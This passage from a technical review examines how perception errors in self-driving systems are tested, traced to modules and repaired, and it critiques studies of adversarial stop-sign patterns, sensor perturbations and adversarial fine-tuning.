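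Records of real crashes are also biased. Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how long these cars drove through glare, fog or dust without crashing. VerifAI's error table has the same weakness, because it listed failures without the passes. Drivers presumably prevented many other crashes by taking over in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

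*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) covers three further deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly engaged. NHTSA's public records of such crashes are redacted and may not show the conditions. Without knowing the visibility in each crash, nobody can count the three as evidence for or against the pattern in the FSD investigation.

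### When rare failures still matter

An engineer still cannot ignore condition B, because risk depends on how much harm a failure does as well as how often it happens. If A makes the detector lose a distant parked car for a single frame and B makes it miss a person lying in the road, most of A's 200 failures may do no damage, but one of B's may kill someone. With the numbers above, B is the larger risk if one of its failures does more than 400 times as much harm as one of A's.

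A large fleet also meets rare conditions regularly. At ten frames a second each, a thousand cars process 36 million frames an hour. On average, 36 of those frames contain B, and the detector fails on 18 of them. An average over all roads can hide local differences. Blowing dust may be rare across a country but common on one desert motorway, and a car that drives there every day needs to cope with it.

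How often a condition occurs naturally hardly matters for security, because an attacker can create it on purpose. Riccio and Tonella accordingly consider pixel changes more relevant to security tests than to tests of ordinary operation. The effort an attack takes matters more. An attacker usually needs access to the car's data to change individual pixels of a camera image, but would only have to move a few bins to recreate one of TrashFuzz's scenes, if the scene works outside the simulator.

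## Tracing a perception error to a component and to the car's behaviour

A perception error does harm only if it changes how the car drives. The tracker, the planner and the brakes act between the detector's output and the car's motion, and new images keep arriving in the meantime. To explain a driving failure, an engineer therefore has to find out whether the detector's error affected the car's motion, and whether the detector was the module that failed.

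### Why one missed frame may not matter

A tracker usually smooths over a short gap in detections. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its last position and speed and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. If none arrives, the tracker keeps the object at its predicted position for a while. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses settings from Baidu's Apollo, with which the tracker drops an object only after six missed frames in a row.

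If a detector misses a stop sign in a share $q$ of frames, independently from one frame to the next, the chance that it misses the sign in six given frames in a row is $q^6$. This chance is one in a million for $q = 0.1$, about 1.6% for $q = 0.5$ and 89% for $q = 0.98$. A detector that misses the sign in half of all frames can therefore still give the planner a steady stop sign. This depends heavily on the misses being independent. Glare tends to affect neighbouring frames alike, and if the misses come in one long streak, the tracker may drop the sign even at a miss rate of 50%.

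Another sensor may also correct the error. A LiDAR can detect a pedestrian the camera missed, although it can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

Finally, the view changes. A sign grows in the image as the car approaches, so a detector that misses it at 40 metres often finds it at 20. Whether that is soon enough depends on the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ needs

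$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 35 miles per hour stops in about 20 metres if it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and in about 36 metres if it brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s². If the planner receives a detection of the stop sign while the car still has enough distance left to stop, earlier misses do no harm, but after that a detection comes too late.

### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the car

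Several research groups have made detectors miss stop signs by printing a pattern on the signs. Wang and colleagues noticed that the earlier studies had counted the frames in which the detector missed the sign, but had not checked whether a car would then drive past it without stopping.

They paired three published attacks with four detectors, in five combinations, and printed full-size signs. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The system had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

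None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, although the strongest had an average miss rate of 71.2%. In one of the other combinations, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, the detector found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker picked up the sign in time for the car to stop.

The 71.2% miss rate overstates the attack's effect. It averages all nine distance bands, and the detector, an old model called YOLOv2, never found the sign beyond 20 metres, with or without the pattern. The unaltered sign's miss rate, calculated the same way, is 66.4%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

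Wang and colleagues then rebuilt the attacks to work at the distances where the car still has time to brake:

| Attack and detector | Average miss rate, original | Average miss rate, rebuilt | Runs past the stop line, original | Runs past the stop line, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
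| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

A miss rate averaged over all distances is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. The rebuilt FTE attack on YOLOv5 has a lower average miss rate than the original RP2 attack, yet it made the car run the stop sign in every test at 35 miles per hour.

The zero violation rates for the original attacks are less certain than they appear. The table leaves out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop even for an unaltered sign, so the zero for RP2 seems to be based on ten runs. Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also deleted detections at random, frame by frame, so long streaks of misses may be rarer in it than on a road.

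How hard the car brakes also affects whether a perception error leads to a violation. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, Wang and colleagues combined three tracker settings with gentle and hard braking. The original FTE attack on YOLOv5 now caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all under gentle braking. This is because a gently braking car must detect the sign by 36 metres away to stop in time, and the detector missed the altered sign in 96% of frames between 30 and 35 metres. With hard braking, the car can detect the sign as late as 20 metres away, and the detector missed it in almost no frames just inside that distance.

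The original attacks were also more successful with pedestrians. A published T-shirt pattern, used unmodified, led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs, but how much of this the pattern caused is hard to tell without a collision rate for an ordinary shirt. The more cautious conclusion is that published stop-sign attacks had no measurable effect on this driving system when it braked hard. Wang and colleagues say it is important for future tests to cover commercial systems such as Tesla's.

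### Attacks on small robot cars

Physical tests remove the doubt about the simulator, but cheap ones usually leave out most of the driving system. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small robot cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network takes the lower half of each camera image and predicts a target point on the road, and a simple controller steers toward it. The cars have no second sensor that could correct a bad prediction.

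Each attack had ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The table shows how far the steering command moved from its normal average, on the robot's own scale, and how much the attack slowed the camera processing.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| Gradient-sign method | 0.272 | 21% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 69% |
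| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | none |
| Dropped frames, images unaltered | 0.083 | 75% |

All of these attacks changed the steering. PGD, the repeated version of the gradient-sign method, also overloaded the processor, because the robot had to compute the attack while driving. Its effect on the steering could come from the altered images or from the resulting delay. Dropping frames (last row) slowed the processing slightly more than PGD did but changed the steering much less, so delay alone probably explains only a small part of PGD's effect.

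It is less clear that PGD's search for harmful pixel changes was responsible for the rest. The attack first added random noise of up to 1 unit, nearly a quarter of the full brightness range, to each input value. The search then took ten steps of 0.01, which could move each value by at most 0.1, so most of the change was random noise. A run with the same noise and no search would have shown whether the search made any difference.

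Nguyen and colleagues showed that altered images can affect the steering of a real machine. They didn't measure lane departures or collisions, so their results don't show that the resulting movements would be dangerous.

### Disturbances that look mild until the car drives

The stop-sign tests suggest that tests of a detector alone exaggerate the danger. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) found in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* that such tests can also miss it. They applied 72 disturbances to camera images and LiDAR scans, including noise, blur, artificial weather and missing regions. No algorithm searched for these disturbances, so they are not adversarial inputs.

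The camera disturbances went to an end-to-end steering network. The LiDAR disturbances went to a modular system that groups laser points into objects and plans a path around them. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested both in three settings:

| Setting | What the researchers ran | What they measured | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Disturbed versions of a 128-second drive | Changes in steering, or lost and displaced objects | 298 |
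| The car's own computers | Recorded sensor data, disturbed during playback | Whether the disturbance runs fast enough for live use | 298 |
| Driving | A Volkswagen Passat on a public street at 20 km/h, with live sensor data disturbed | Failures, path and steering | 119 |

In the second setting, 16 disturbances were too slow to use. For example, one snow simulation took about 35 seconds per LiDAR scan. The researchers drove with the other 56. At the highest strength, 15 of 36 camera disturbances and 16 of 20 LiDAR disturbances led to a failure, such as leaving the road, steering too sharply or hitting a parked car.

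The recorded data gave only a rough idea of which ones would fail:

| Disturbance | Effect on recorded data | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: blur like patterned glass | Mean squared steering error of 0.23 | Failed at the three highest strengths |
| Camera: artificial raindrops | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Finished at the highest strength |
| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96.5% of objects still detected | Failed at all three strengths |
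| LiDAR: random removal of points | 73.9% of objects still detected | Finished at the highest strength |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure on the street was 0.56. For LiDAR, the correlation between lost objects and failure was 0.40. An engineer could use recorded data to find many of the harmful disturbances, but would dismiss others as harmless.

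Lambertenghi and colleagues add that the five worst camera settings on recorded data did not overlap with the five worst on the street, but this means little because they appear to have driven each disturbance only once at each strength. Each failure rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, and about three dozen camera settings tie for the worst. With one run per strength, a single failure is also weak evidence. The car hit something at the highest strength of one filter after completing 96% of the route, which could have been bad luck. The blur failures are more convincing because the car oversteered at three different strengths.

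Much of the mismatch probably comes from feedback, which recorded data can't reproduce. On the street, a small steering error moves the car to one side. The next image then shows the road from an unfamiliar position, so the next error may be larger. The end-to-end network also has no tracker to smooth out its mistakes.

In the LiDAR runs that finished, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres on average. The missed detections came in short gaps, so a parked car would disappear from the detections and then reappear. The LiDAR recorded five scans per second, so at 20 km/h the car moves 1.1 metres between scans. Missing an adjacent parked car for a few scans can be enough to cause a collision, and repeated gaps keep changing the planned path. These runs would be worth repeating with a tracker that keeps undetected objects for longer.

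The failures also clustered at particular places on the route. Five of the six categories of camera disturbance contributed to oversteering in the same part of the route, and five categories of LiDAR disturbance led to collisions at the same early point. A description such as "the car fails under blur" is therefore incomplete without the location, because the same blur might have no effect on a wide, straight road.

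The artificial raindrops looked fairly harmful on recorded data and harmless on the street, but with real raindrops on the windscreen, the original camera network failed in all three runs, after 35% to 61% of the route. The route with real rain was somewhat longer, but the car failed well before the end, so the extra distance probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Detections that score well and still cause a crash

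The mismatch can be much more extreme if an algorithm looks for it. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, left the images alone and searched for errors in the list of detected vehicles that the planner receives. They wanted detections that are as accurate as possible but still make the planner crash. If $y$ is the true scene, $\hat{y}$ the detected one, $m$ a perception score and $r$ a driving measure that is negative after a rule violation, the search solves

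$$\max_{\hat{y}}\; m(\hat{y}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r < 0$$

The search first deletes one vehicle at a time from the planner's input for a whole scenario. If a deletion causes a collision, the algorithm looks for a shorter period of missing detections that still causes one. It then restores some of those detections with small random errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that raises the score and still results in a crash.

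They tested two planners in five scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Before the search, they adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario. The search still found a crash in all five. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection and an average position error of 6 centimetres across 389 correct detections were enough to cause a crash. The detections in that crash scored 0.98 out of 1. In most of the crashes, the detections scored above the 99th percentile for BEVFusion, a strong camera and LiDAR detector, on scenes from the public driving dataset nuScenes. Following another car in the same lane was harder to attack. One crash there took 63 missed detections and an average position error of 55 centimetres.

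Sadeghi and colleagues then randomly added, removed and slightly shifted detections. As these changes grew, the share of runs that ended in a crash fell quickly, while the perception score fell more slowly. The failures are isolated among similar detections that score about as high and that the planner handles safely.

An isolated failure is very hard to turn into a failure pattern. The left-turn crash involves 390 vehicle positions and angles over time. Nearly all sequences that fit the description "small position errors during a left turn" are harmless, and a description that fits only the crashes would have to give many of the numbers almost exactly. If the crash required ten independent errors each to fall in a particular tenth of their usual range, only one sequence in ten billion would meet that requirement, and nobody could summarise the ten ranges in a useful phrase.

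A mechanism may be general even if each example of it is isolated. In some of the crashes, the errors shifted a vehicle's position a little further in each of several frames. If the detected position drifts by 5 centimetres per frame at ten frames per second, a tracker will misjudge the vehicle's speed by about 0.5 metres per second, even though no single position is far wrong. A person can understand a condition like "position errors that drift in one direction", and an engineer could test it by generating new drifting errors and measuring how often the car crashes. This would be a much better test than collecting more isolated examples.

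The probability of these crashes is also unclear. A statistical model of BEVFusion's errors gave the error sequences a high likelihood, but the probability of a crash also depends on how many such sequences exist. Sadeghi and colleagues can't compute that probability. The 100 crash-free samples per scenario are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%.

### Checking each module separately

When a car with a modular driving system crashes, the engineer needs to know which module to investigate. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present a search for crashes in which only one chosen module makes an error. They tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

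The main difficulty is that one module's error spoils the input of the next. MoDitector, their tool, therefore judges each module by the information it received:

- It compares the perception module's boxes with the true positions of the objects.
- It compares each predicted path with the object's true path, after shifting the true path by the perception error.
- It checks whether the planned path hits any object where the earlier modules placed it.
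- It compares the car's movement with the plan to judge the control module.

A planner that drives into a pedestrian the detector missed passes its check, because its plan was safe given the input it received. MoDitector counts only errors that occur shortly before the collision and exceed a set tolerance. Its search favours scenarios with a large error in the chosen module, small errors in the other modules and a short distance to a collision.

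Older search tools seldom produce such clear cases. One tool found 98 collisions, 9 of which involved errors in perception alone. Another found 265, only 6 of which did, and the checks couldn't assign 190 of the 265 to one module. MoDitector found 216.7 single-module failures in total, including 55.3 in perception, while the best older method found 79.0 single-module failures in total.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues also ran a test that supports the stop-sign result. They took scenarios where the car had driven safely and distorted the perception module's boxes. Distortions of up to 10% led to a driving failure in about 3% of cases, and distortions of up to 50% in about 19%.

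The perception check itself has a weakness. For $N$ detected objects within a range $D$, the error is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{D-d_n}{D}\,\text{IoU}_n$$

where $d_n$ is the distance to object $n$ and $\text{IoU}_n$ is the overlap between its box and the true one. The weighting is meant to make close objects count for more. But take a range of 50 metres and two cars, 10 and 40 metres away. If the detector finds both perfectly, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the error is 0.5. If it misses the far car, the sum contains only the near one, and the error falls to 0.2. The code may treat missed objects differently from the formula, but anyone who uses such a check should first try it on perfect and obviously bad detections.

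The definition of a single-module failure also excludes many crashes an engineer would want to explain, because several modules often make errors together. And a module can make an error just before a collision without causing it. If another vehicle rear-ends the test car while the test car's detector is misplacing a parked van, the check attributes the crash to perception.

### Replacing one module's output

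A more direct test is to correct the suspected module and see whether the failure goes away. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues do this inside the perception system, where camera and LiDAR data pass through about ten modules that detect, combine and track objects.

The IRCA method first records every module's output and looks for four kinds of fault: a missing object, an object that isn't there, a wrong class, or a wrong position, speed or size. It uses a map of the connections between modules to narrow down which faults could have caused others. IRCA then replaces a suspect module's output with the correct one and runs the system again. If the failure disappears, that module was part of the cause. Ten modules give 1,024 combinations of replaced and unreplaced outputs, so IRCA uses the map to rule out whole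 groups of combinations at once.

Replacing the last module's output with the correct output always removes the failure, whatever caused it, so this doesn't identify the source. To find the source, the engineer has to work back through the modules and distinguish those that made an error from those that only passed one on.

In tests based on real faults that users had reported in Autoware, an open-source driving system, IRCA reached an average F1 score of 95.39%. In other tests, it found 89.83% of the faults that the researchers had inserted. They also tried the method on a real vehicle and on Apollo. The correct outputs come from the simulator or, for the real vehicle, from recorded logs. On an ordinary road, someone would first have to establish them.

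IRCA assumes that when there are several faults, each is enough to cause the failure alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found no reported faults in Autoware that break this assumption, and leave such cases to future work. But sensor fusion could easily produce them. Suppose the system reports a pedestrian if either the camera or the LiDAR detects one. It then misses a pedestrian only if both sensors miss them, and correcting either sensor's output removes the failure. An engineer who corrects only one sensor's output will therefore blame that sensor. Fog is a likely cause of such joint failures because it interferes with both sensors.

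### A faulty module is not a scene condition

Suppose IRCA traces a missed pedestrian to the camera detector. The engineer knows which module to work on and what kind of error it made, but not why it made it in that scene. The pedestrian may have stood in glare, worn dark clothes or been half hidden by a van. Correcting the detector's output removes the error in all of these cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

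MoDitector's 55.3 perception failures have the same gap, since they could all come from one scene condition or from dozens. To find out, the engineer has to look for slices among them and change the suspected conditions one by one, as with any other batch of failures.

Attribution still makes that search easier. Suppose a car has 100 collisions, 40 of them in low sun. IRCA or a similar method traces 40 of the 100 to the camera detector, and 30 of those 40 happened in low sun. Removing the planner's failures makes low sun stand out much more clearly, because it was present in 75% of the detector's collisions but only 40% of all collisions. The engineer still needs to know how often the car drove safely in low sun.

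The same condition can also cause errors in different modules. In low sun, the detector might miss a pedestrian, or it might find the pedestrian late and leave the planner too little time to react smoothly. Repairing the detector would fix the first failure, and a more cautious planner might prevent the second. An end-to-end network like the one in the Passat has no separate modules, so of the two explanations, only a description of the scene is available.

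## Using a failure pattern to improve the detector

An engineer can retrain a detector without finding a failure pattern. The simplest repair is to label the failing images correctly, add them to the training data and train again. Finding a pattern, describing it and testing it takes much more work. For retraining, that work is worthwhile only if the pattern leads to a better detector than the raw failures would, or to an equally good one with less data.

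### Training on failures without naming them

Adversarial training is the best-known way to train on failures without a pattern. It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search attacks the current network by changing pixels, and the outer search adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the resulting error. Each adjustment changes the network's weaknesses, so the attack has to run again. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation.

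A version that takes less computation is to attack the network once, add the resulting images to the training data and fine-tune the network (continue training it from its current parameters). The network then learns to withstand attacks designed against it before fine-tuning, but other attacks may work better against the fine-tuned network.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) measures this drop for image classifiers. On ImageNet, the robust classifiers got between 50% and 84% of ordinary photographs right, compared with a reference accuracy of 93.58%. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but a substantial gap remained between networks of the same design.

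How much ordinary performance is lost depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) covers two networks that identify where a photograph was taken by matching it to stored images. After three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had lowered their ordinary recall by 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points, while a gentler method had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. Plain training eventually made the networks somewhat more robust, but with about three times the loss of recall.

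An object detector's training has to protect both the class and the position of each box. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two methods that do this, MTD and CWAT, and an alternative called RobustDet. RobustDet first estimates whether an attacker has altered the image, then processes altered and ordinary images with different weights. It has a higher AP than MTD and CWAT on both kinds of image, so at least some of those two methods' loss in AP seems avoidable.

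Chen and colleagues tried the version that needs fewer resources on YOLOv8, with 416 altered stop-sign images from each attack. The table gives the AP on stop signs. RP2 is one of the printed-sign attacks, and a dash marks a combination they didn't test.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested under random noise | Gradient-sign method | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original detector) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
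| Random noise | – | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gradient-sign method | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.99 | 0.86 | – |
| RP2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| A quarter of each | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Training on RP2 made the detector worse under all three other disturbances. Training on random noise, which involves no search for failures, protected it against the gradient-sign method as well as any other training did. Results for openpilot's distance estimates were similar. Under Auto-PGD at close range, training on random noise cut the average error from 34.45 metres to 7.43, while training on the gradient-sign method cut it only to 16.83. A repair experiment therefore needs a control that trains on undirected changes. Without one, researchers may credit the search for failures with an improvement that noise would also have produced.

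Chen and colleagues also warn of a drawback. After training on the mixture, the distance model's average error between 60 and 80 metres was −43.04 metres under random noise. This measurement needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because the same model was off by less than 1.5 metres at that range under each of the three deliberate attacks.

### The VATLD experiment

Gou and colleagues compared undirected failures with failures chosen according to a pattern. Their search of a learned code had produced 6,803 altered traffic lights that the Bosch detector missed. They set half aside for testing and fine-tuned the detector on the other 3,401 and the original training data.

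For the guided version, they used the analysts' finding that the detector was fragile on dark lights of unclear colour. They ran up to five more searches on each light in that part of the code. In these searches they fixed the dimensions for darkness and colour, along with three others picked at random, so that the detector had to be fooled in different ways. This added 1,242 altered lights. The table gives the AP, which for the two fine-tuned versions is averaged over five training runs.

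| | Original detector | Undirected failures | Undirected and guided failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered lights added | 0 | 3,401 | 4,643 |
| Adversarial test images | 0.368 | 0.528 | 0.564 |
| Ordinary test images | 0.478 | 0.504 | 0.518 |
| – green lights | 0.752 | 0.732 | 0.716 |
| – yellow lights | 0.560 | 0.682 | 0.758 |
| – red lights | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that the analysts' findings improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy, but the guided version also had 37% more altered lights. The first 3,401 altered lights raised the AP on adversarial images by 0.160. Another 1,242 undirected ones would add 0.058 if the gain grew in proportion to the number of examples, or 0.027 if it grew with the square root of that number. The guided version gained a further 0.036, which lies between the two estimates, so the larger number of examples could explain the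 whole increase.

On ordinary images, the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.013 to 0.014, about as large as the gap between the two versions. With so few runs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.006 to 0.034. The gap on adversarial images is too large to be chance variation between runs, but the adversarial test has other problems.

All the adversarial test images came from training scenes, so each detector had trained on the unaltered version of every test light. Gou and colleagues also split the lights at random, and a training photograph contains about two lights on average, so one photograph could supply both a training light and a test light. They don't say whether they kept the test lights out of the 1,242 extra searches. If they didn't, the guided detector trained on other altered versions of some of its test lights.

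More importantly, the search had made the test images to fool the original detector. A better score on them shows that the new detector withstands those old attacks, but it may still fail against attacks designed for it. In *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks built on other networks did little damage to a detector called DETR, while an attack aimed directly at it cut its AP from 42.1% to 0.97%. Gou and colleagues could have repeated their search on the fine-tuned detectors and recorded how far it had to move each light.

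The guided detector's whole gain on ordinary images comes from yellow lights. It got worse on green lights and stayed the same on red ones. The overall AP matches a plain average of four classes, with switched-off lights counted as zero. That average gives yellow and green equal weight, although yellow phases are short and a car meets far more green lights. If each colour were weighted by how often it appears, the guided detector would score worse than the original once green lights outnumbered yellow ones by more than about 5.5 to one. Missing a green light may only cause an unnecessary stop, so this doesn't settle which detector is safer, but the repair did introduce new errors.

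Another of their experiments provides better evidence that naming patterns helps improve the detector. The analysts noticed that the training data had too few bright red lights and too few yellow ones, so Gou and colleagues generated 475 bright red lights and 465 yellow ones without attacking the detector. The AP on red lights rose from 0.599 to 0.643, although adding thousands of adversarial lights had not changed it. The AP on yellow lights rose to 0.582, but that increase was within the variation between runs.

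The red result suggests that a few hundred well-chosen examples can improve the detector in ways that several thousand undirected failures can't. However, the analysts found this weakness in the detector's results on the test images, and Gou and colleagues then measured the improvement on the same images. They also had no control with 940 randomly chosen lights. A second test set from other roads would show whether bright red lights are a general weakness or one specific to this dataset.

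### Other repairs guided by patterns

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the hypothesis-based method GH-ESD, tested a repair for the pattern "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They fine-tuned a detector on 3,252 photographs containing bicycles, once in the ordinary way and once with guidance from the pattern. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 28.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 33.6% with guided fine-tuning.

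Both versions used the same photographs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The guided version used GroupDRO, a method that sorts objects into groups and gives more weight to groups with higher error. Here the groups depended on the object's class and on whether the photograph probably contained a partly hidden bicycle. After each training step, the method multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta L}$, where $L$ is the group's error and $\eta$ is 0.00001. Ten passes through the photographs in batches of 16 take about 2,040 steps. If one group's error stayed higher than another's by 1 throughout, its relative weight would grow by a factor of only

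$$e^{0.00001 \times 2{,}040} \approx 1.02$$

A 2% change in weight is unlikely to raise the AP by five percentage points. The guided version also used a learning rate five times higher, so each step changed the network more, and it gave all groups equal weight from the start, so rare kinds of object counted as much as common ones. Either difference could have produced the gain without the pattern. To test this, Zhang and colleagues would need a run with the same learning rate and randomly assigned groups.

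They report results for bicycles as a whole, but not for partly hidden bicycles or for any other class. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the repair fixed the failures it was aimed at, or that it avoided making the detection of people and cars worse. They also repaired image classifiers, this time comparing their method with other slice discovery methods instead of with random data. The differences between their results and those of the best of these methods were within the spread between runs.

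*HiBug2* (2025) compares its chosen images with an equal number of random ones. Its algorithm ranks combinations of tags by how badly a detector does on them, then picks new images that match the worst combinations. Adding 500 of these images from KITTI raised the detector's AP from 0.651 to 0.683, while adding 500 random images raised it only to 0.655. These figures are averages over five runs, but the paper doesn't report their spread.

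This is the clearest evidence from a driving dataset that patterns help to choose training data. But images from the worst slices may contain more cars and pedestrians than random images, which would have given the detector more labelled objects to learn from. The experiment also has no control that uses 500 images the detector got wrong, chosen without tags. And the patterns were not the kind a person would name and check. The algorithm found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak combinations of three tags for each of the four detectors tested.

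Even so, tags have a practical advantage over raw failures. An engineer has to label an image to know that the detector failed on it, but a tagging model can search millions of unlabelled frames for "partly hidden pedestrian". The engineer then pays people to label only the matches.

Two studies of moving systems also compared ways of choosing training data while keeping the amount equal. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), an indoor navigation robot failed in 46% of its runs, and its failures clustered around features such as blank walls and thin objects. After training on 40,000 extra samples from such places, it failed in 18% of runs, compared with 34% after training on as many samples collected evenly. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing generated training data for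 a driving model, using the same number of training steps for each. Choosing data according to a map of earlier failures worked better than uniform or random choice, and updating the map after each round of training helped further.

Both results support collecting data where a system fails, but neither shows that anyone needs to describe those places in words. The robot's engineers might have done just as well by collecting samples wherever it had crashed.

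In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repair image classifiers with generated pictures. They find a rare attribute, such as red hair, on which the classifier does badly, edit training photographs to add it, and use a vision-language model to reject bad edits. They point out that earlier repairs could harm performance on images the model had classified correctly, and claim that theirs introduces no new errors. Their closest equivalent to a random control is a generator given only the class name.

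The procedure finds weak attributes on a validation set and measures the repair on the same set, which biases the result in favour of any repair. Some attributes will have looked weak partly by chance, and a retrained classifier will tend to do better on them whatever images it trained on. Measuring the repair on a separate set of photographs would avoid this.

Retraining can also work without any knowledge of the failures. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) fine-tuned a segmentation network on simulated driving images with generic disturbances, such as noise, blur and colour changes. The overlap between its output and the correct labels rose from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain and from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog. The rain result is more impressive because the disturbances included artificial fog but not artificial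 rain.

The overlap also rose in clear weather, from 0.663 to 0.718, probably because the extra images showed a street that was not in the original training data. Lambertenghi and colleagues had no control with undisturbed images of that street, but the gains in rain and fog are much larger than the gain in clear weather, so the disturbances themselves probably helped. An engineer who spent weeks establishing that the network fails in rain would need a better result than this to justify the effort.

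### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would start with one detector and fine-tune four copies of it:

| Added training data | What the copy controls for |
|---|---|
| None, only more training on the original data | The effect of further training |
| Randomly chosen images | The effect of more data |
| Failures chosen at random | The effect of training on failures |
| Images chosen according to the pattern | – |

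The last three copies should receive the same number of labelled objects, and all four should train with the same learning rate and number of steps. In VATLD's case, the failures copy would get 1,242 more undirected altered lights in place of the guided ones. Analysts' time also costs money, so if finding the pattern costs as much as labelling 5,000 more images, a second version of the test should give those images to the random copy.

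Each version of the detector needs enough training runs for a difference between versions to stand out from the variation between runs. With the spread that Gou and colleagues report, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.014 in AP would require about 15 runs of each version, but they ran five.

The engineer should then run new attacks on every copy, using the same search budget and starting images from roads that don't appear in any of the training data. At least one attack should be of a kind not used in training, since Chen and colleagues found that protection against one attack can come with greater vulnerability to another.

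Because fresh attacks measure performance only on altered images, the test also needs real photographs of the named condition, such as dark traffic lights of unclear colour. These should be collected without looking at the detector's results, and people should check that each one shows the condition. If the copy trained on the pattern does better on these photographs than the copy trained on the failures, knowing the pattern has helped. If the two do equally well, the engineer could have skipped the analysis and trained on the failures.

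Finally, the engineer should check for new failures object by object. Suppose the original detector misses 100 of 1,000 real lights, and the repaired one finds 40 of those but misses 25 that the original found. The total falls from 100 to 85, which hides the 25 new errors. Any retraining causes some new errors, so the engineer can use the copy retrained with no added data to estimate how many to expect. If that copy makes 20 new errors of all kinds and the repaired detector makes 25, nearly all on green lights, the repair has probably created a new failure pattern.

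### Repairs that leave the detector unchanged

A failure pattern may be more useful for finding other repairs than for retraining the detector. The Bosch detector's fragile lights were far away, in shade or partly hidden. More training images might help with all three, but each suggests a different repair. A longer camera lens would make distant lights larger in the image, and different exposure settings might bring out lights in the shade, but neither would help with a light hidden behind a tree.

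A detailed map that records where the traffic lights are could help with the hidden light. When the car approaches a recorded light and the detector finds none, the car can slow down or alert the driver. This avoids the difficulty of recognising a missed light, because the car relies on the light's recorded position instead of the failed detection. The map doesn't help with temporary lights at roadworks or lights whose colour the detector gets wrong.

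Adding another type of sensor works best when the failure pattern doesn't affect that sensor too. LiDAR could help detect a white trailer that a camera can't distinguish from a bright sky. It would help less in fog, and it wouldn't help identify the colour of a traffic light. An engineer who knows only that the detector fails, and not when, has no way to choose between sensors.

If no sensor solves the problem, the manufacturer can remove the condition from the operational design domain. The car then needs a monitor that detects the condition early enough to stop safely or hand over to a driver. This is difficult when the condition is rare. Suppose heavy glare fills 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor detects it in 95 of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. It will give 95 minutes of correct warnings and 198 minutes of false ones. Drivers may start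 to ignore warnings that are wrong about two-thirds of the time, and a robotaxi that pulls over at each warning would make many unnecessary stops.

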